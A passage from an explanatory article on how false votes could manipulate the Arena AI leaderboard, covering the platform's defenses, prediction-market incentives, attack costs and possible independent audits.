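A developer promoting its own model might avoid most of the prompt cost because it already knows how the model writes. The researchers also concede that no defense can fully stop someone who hires enough real people to vote.

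The platform can also leave suspicious votes out of the scores, as Arena already does when users ask for a model's name. If only one in five false votes counts, the attacker needs five times as many false votes.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that by early 2025, the platform was using Cloudflare's bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. The leaderboard's current protections are less clear. Arena's policy of April 2026 mentions sampling adjustments for "leaderboard integrity", but it lists no defenses against false votes and gives no error rates. Keeping some details secret makes sense, since attackers could use them, but Arena could publish error rates without revealing how its tests work.

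### Bets on the leaderboard

People outside the AI industry now have a reason to influence the ranking. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026), by the bot-detection company Castle, describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the year. The winner is the company whose model is highest on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Since November 2025, Arena has given every model a unique rank, so even a tiny lead could decide the bet.

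An attack pays only if the expected winnings exceed its cost. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* lists a smaller market, with about $95,000 in total trades but only $17,000 available to trade against. At the prompt costs in the table above, even the cheapest attack would lose money there. An attack could be profitable in a larger market or a closer race.

Castle also describes a case in which fake activity affected a bet. In June 2026, a song dropped from first to fourth on Spotify's daily US chart after Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams. By then, the betting site Kalshi had already paid out based on the original chart. There is no public proof that a gambler bought the streams.

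Arena has no confirmed case of this kind. In the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the platform said it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only modestly reassuring, because the 2024 test missed many anomalous users. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have made more than $10,000 by voting with a script and betting on the results. The platform replied that its protections would defeat a simple script, but it isn't clear from the exchange whether those votes had counted.

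### What an independent audit would show

All the vote counts from both teams come from simulations, which can't show how many false votes would get past Arena's current defenses. With Arena's agreement, an independent auditor could measure this by submitting known false votes, which Arena would process as usual but keep out of the published scores. With 400 such votes, the auditor could estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, the share that would have counted. To measure false alarms, the auditor would also have to put known honest voters through the same checks.

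To look for past manipulation, an auditor would need the time and an anonymous account code for every vote, including rejected ones. The auditor could then search for groups of accounts that favored the same model and refit the scores without those accounts' votes. The public data aren't enough for this.

Another check would be to verify the identity of a random sample of visitors and compare their votes with everyone else's. Detecting a 10-point increase in a model's score from false votes with 90% power would take about 12,600 decisive votes on that model from verified visitors. That is almost four times the 3,309 decisive votes that Gemini 4 Carbon had in mid-November. This check could expose a large manipulation, but it would probably miss one just big enough to swap the top two models.
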